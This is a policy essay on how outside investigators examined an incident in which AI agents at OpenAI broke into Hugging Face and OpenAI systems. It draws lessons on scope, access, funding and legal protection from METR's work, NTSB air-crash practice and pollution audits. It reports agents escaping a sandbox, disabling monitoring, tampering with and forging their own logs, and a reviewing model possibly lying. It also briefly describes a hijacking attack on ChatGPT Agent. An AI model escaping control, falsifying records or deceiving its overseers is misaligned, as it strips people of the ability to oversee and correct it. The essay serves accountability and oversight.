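The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they had AI agents read it using GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents. The model often sided with the agents it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's action was plainly malicious and deceptive. METR could not rule out that the model lied. Small changes in the instructions also changed the results. A strict search found that 20% of agents wanted to tamper with their own records, while looser searches put the figure at about 50%.

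Tampering is a problem for any investigation that relies on those records. METR found that agents had made false entries in about 7% of them. The ones it found were small, obvious tests, but a more ambitious forgery would be harder to find.

Security investigators are used to intruders who edit logs, so they check each record against one the intruder couldn't reach, much as the engineers did in the ROME case. METR could ask for data but couldn't query OpenAI's infrastructure directly. A joint team could have compared the agents' records with network traffic for the same hours.

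OpenAI's security advisers, including CrowdStrike, worked separately from METR. OpenAI had hired CrowdStrike to help its outside lawyers. METR's terms excluded how training had produced the behaviour, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, and OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. As a result, the public has an outside account of how the agents behaved but not of how OpenAI's defences failed.

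### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's plan covers containment, monitoring, training and incident response. The company now bars high-risk tests from reaching the internet directly or through another service, and puts two independent layers of network protection around them. It has extended automated monitoring of models' reasoning to training and testing, and is adding training rewards that discourage unsafe behaviour.

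The most important change for cooperation is that when a serious alert reaches the safety, security and research teams, they are expected to pause the run unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. In June, responders knew about the message board but let the run continue, and the leaders responsible for incident response still hadn't grasped the board's significance in July. OpenAI is also writing down which teams must respond to misaligned behaviour and who can stop a run.

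OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI designed this monitoring after seeing the incident, and the next incident may look different.

It also reports that agents can be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they run with the instructions and software customers get. A hundredfold reduction from 700 attackers would still leave seven. One agent found the Hugging Face credentials and also discovered the first way to extract data from its servers, so a few agents could be enough to start an attack, even if they progressed more slowly without the others.

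### Agreeing the terms of a joint test

The company and the outside team should first agree on the scope. A narrow scope lets investigators start quickly, while the evidence is fresh, but it can exclude important events. METR's investigation covered events only up to 13 July, a restriction that Fortune (2026) also noted, so it left out the agents' seizure of administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research network on 19 July. An agreement could set the opening questions and still let investigators pursue any further evidence about the same agents. If readers most want to know about topics the report lists as excluded, the scope was probably too narrow.

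The next things to settle are access and confidentiality. Investigators should learn how the company selected its data and draw a random sample of their own. They should also ask what evidence responders have moved or deleted. For example, when OpenAI rebuilt the package service on 6 July, the new version started without the old messages, but the company says it preserved the old storage.

Working on the company's premises limits what an outsider can copy, and companies have some reason to insist on it. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May. It doesn't believe they reached anything sensitive, but it treated both cases as near misses and spent more on security. If a company refuses to let records leave the building, it should give outsiders enough time to read them there.

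The team needs people who can read network logs and people who can interpret a model's behaviour, and they should examine the same events together. In 2025, testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation combined ordinary software flaws with a way of hijacking the model inside OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. The combination let them take over a user's session about half the time. Testers who knew only software or only models would probably have missed this attack. If the two groups produce separate reports that disagree, as happened over the agents' motive, the team has failed to combine their skills.

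Before testing starts, the parties should decide how to handle dangerous findings, including whom testers will call if they discover an attack in progress. Testers also need AI tools whose filters won't block the material. METR ran into the same kind of filters as Hugging Face until OpenAI gave it a version of the model without them.

The final report will have to leave out some methods, but it should explain each omission. OpenAI limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to protect its intellectual property, although METR's private report included more than 100. Readers need to know whether a company withheld a detail because it could be used as a weapon or because it is a trade secret, since only the second reason becomes unimportant when everyone's safety depends on that detail.

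METR's terms have changed most on the right to publish. Anthropic could have vetoed all of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it made no redactions. In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) under terms that let it disclose when Anthropic had removed something important. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors, but METR could still list in general terms what was missing.

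These terms leave room for public disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can see that the experts disagree, but can't check who is right. Publication also helps lawmakers. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) said that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have actually done.

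The last step is a retest, because until outsiders test a repair, they have only the company's word that it works. Companies can easily put off the retest once the public has lost interest, so the agreement should set a date for it and specify who pays. The same team should repeat the original test and add a new variation, since a developer can train a model to pass the exact test it failed. In a separate exercise in 2026, METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and found gaps, and the company widened its coverage.

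### Who tests AI companies now

Three arrangements for outside testing cover the leading American companies, and all of them depend on a company's consent.

| Tester | Basis for access | Source of money | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | An agreement for each assessment | No fee from the company, but free use of its models | Findings, with notes on important redactions |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary cooperation | British taxpayers | Selected results |
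| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Testing agreements with five companies by May 2026 | American taxpayers | Very little since it stopped publishing research |

METR has negotiated the clearest public terms, but a company can decline to invite it back. The UK institute has both security and alignment staff, and has published results that a company might have preferred to keep quiet, including its cyber-range tests of OpenAI's models. It can also retest a safeguard after the developer repairs it. It has had to report unsanctioned behaviour by agents in its own cyber tests, so outside testers need good containment too.

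The American centre signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024. It is well placed to combine classified knowledge about attackers with early access to models. Without published research, outsiders can't easily judge whether its agreements improve safeguards.

### Air accidents as a model

In an air accident investigation, the manufacturer knows most about the aircraft and has most to lose from the findings. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) deals with this long-standing problem through a "party system". The board leads the investigation and invites organisations whose products, staff or activities were involved to take part, if they can supply useful specialists. The aviation regulator takes part by law.

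These specialists join groups on subjects such as engines, structures or flight operations, each led by an NTSB investigator. They help gather and check the facts. Parties can't send lawyers or insurers, and can't release information without the board's permission. They can propose conclusions at the end, but the NTSB's staff write the analysis and its board members vote on the probable cause.

Under such a system, OpenAI, Hugging Face and the maker of the package service would all have supplied engineers in July. One group might have examined the networks and another the agents' reasoning, under a leader who answered to none of the companies. That leader would also have set the dates and could have demanded records, as the NTSB can by subpoena. Peer review in the nuclear industry relies instead on members' goodwill.

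*Safety in the Skies* (2000), a RAND study that the NTSB commissioned, warned that under the party system, parties facing lawsuits have a conflict of interest, and that the NTSB depended too heavily on their expertise. It recommended using more specialists from universities and government laboratories. Victims' families have complained that they can't take part in investigations although the manufacturer can. After TWA Flight 800 exploded in 1996, investigators suspected overheated vapour in a fuel tank, but it took Boeing until 1999 to give them a 1980 study of heat in the tanks of a military version of the same aircraft.

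The NTSB can punish parties that break its rules. In 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash involving the company's Autopilot system, because Tesla had released information without permission. In 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to investigative information for a similar breach. Excluding a company protects the process but deprives investigators of its knowledge, which would be a greater loss when investigating an AI model that only the developer can run.

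An AI investigator would also have less time to secure evidence than an air-crash investigator, who can keep wreckage in a hangar for months, because responders have to rebuild compromised servers at once to stop the attack. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff were removing accounts and disabling message boards within hours. An investigating body would therefore need standing rules about what to copy first.

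### Payment and independence

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to the company's models and would have struggled to read the records without it. The free access probably matters less than the prospect of future invitations. METR acknowledges that it was aware it might discourage companies from bringing in outsiders, and that this affected judgment calls in drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

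Changing who selects and pays the investigator could help. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, in a randomised experiment published in 2013. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

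The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show that central payment would work alone. Somebody can also recheck a pollution reading, which has a correct value, but honest investigators may disagree about an agent's motive. Still, AI companies could pay into a common fund that assigns investigators, so that no company could reward a lenient report with more work. The companies would also have to give up control over investigators' access.

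### Lawsuits and candour

Legal pressure began on 4 August, the day before METR's second visit, when a group of Republican state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence. Park, writing for the trade site Forkast, saw the demand as preparation for possible lawsuits. Such a demand helps investigators by preserving records that a company might otherwise delete, but it also gives employees a reason to choose their words carefully when an outsider asks what went wrong.

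California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Bonta relied partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, citing its October report that agents had disabled monitoring and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and pointed to its published reports.

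KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explained that the state's law on advanced AI hadn't required OpenAI to report the break-in. Another company's lawyers might conclude that it is safer to publish less. But Bonta also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators while disclosing only 27 publicly. If OpenAI had published all of them, he could not have made that complaint. The lawsuit therefore gives companies reasons both to publish less and to publish more, and it is too early to tell which they will do.

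The fines alone are unlikely to decide it. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, about what METR's free model access was worth. A court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, which could cost far more.

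Companies often hire security investigators through their lawyers to try to keep the findings out of court, but this doesn't always work. In 2020 a US judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report on its data breach that the security firm Mandiant had prepared for the bank's lawyers. If a company can't be sure the findings will stay secret, it may ask for less in writing, which leaves its engineers with less to learn from.

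Under US aviation law, people suing for damages can use the facts gathered by National Transportation Safety Board investigators as evidence, but not the board's report on the probable cause. An AI law could likewise protect investigators' analysis and candid interviews while leaving logs and dates available to courts. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the protection also applies when a state asks for fines or a court order, since the aviation rule covers suits for damages.
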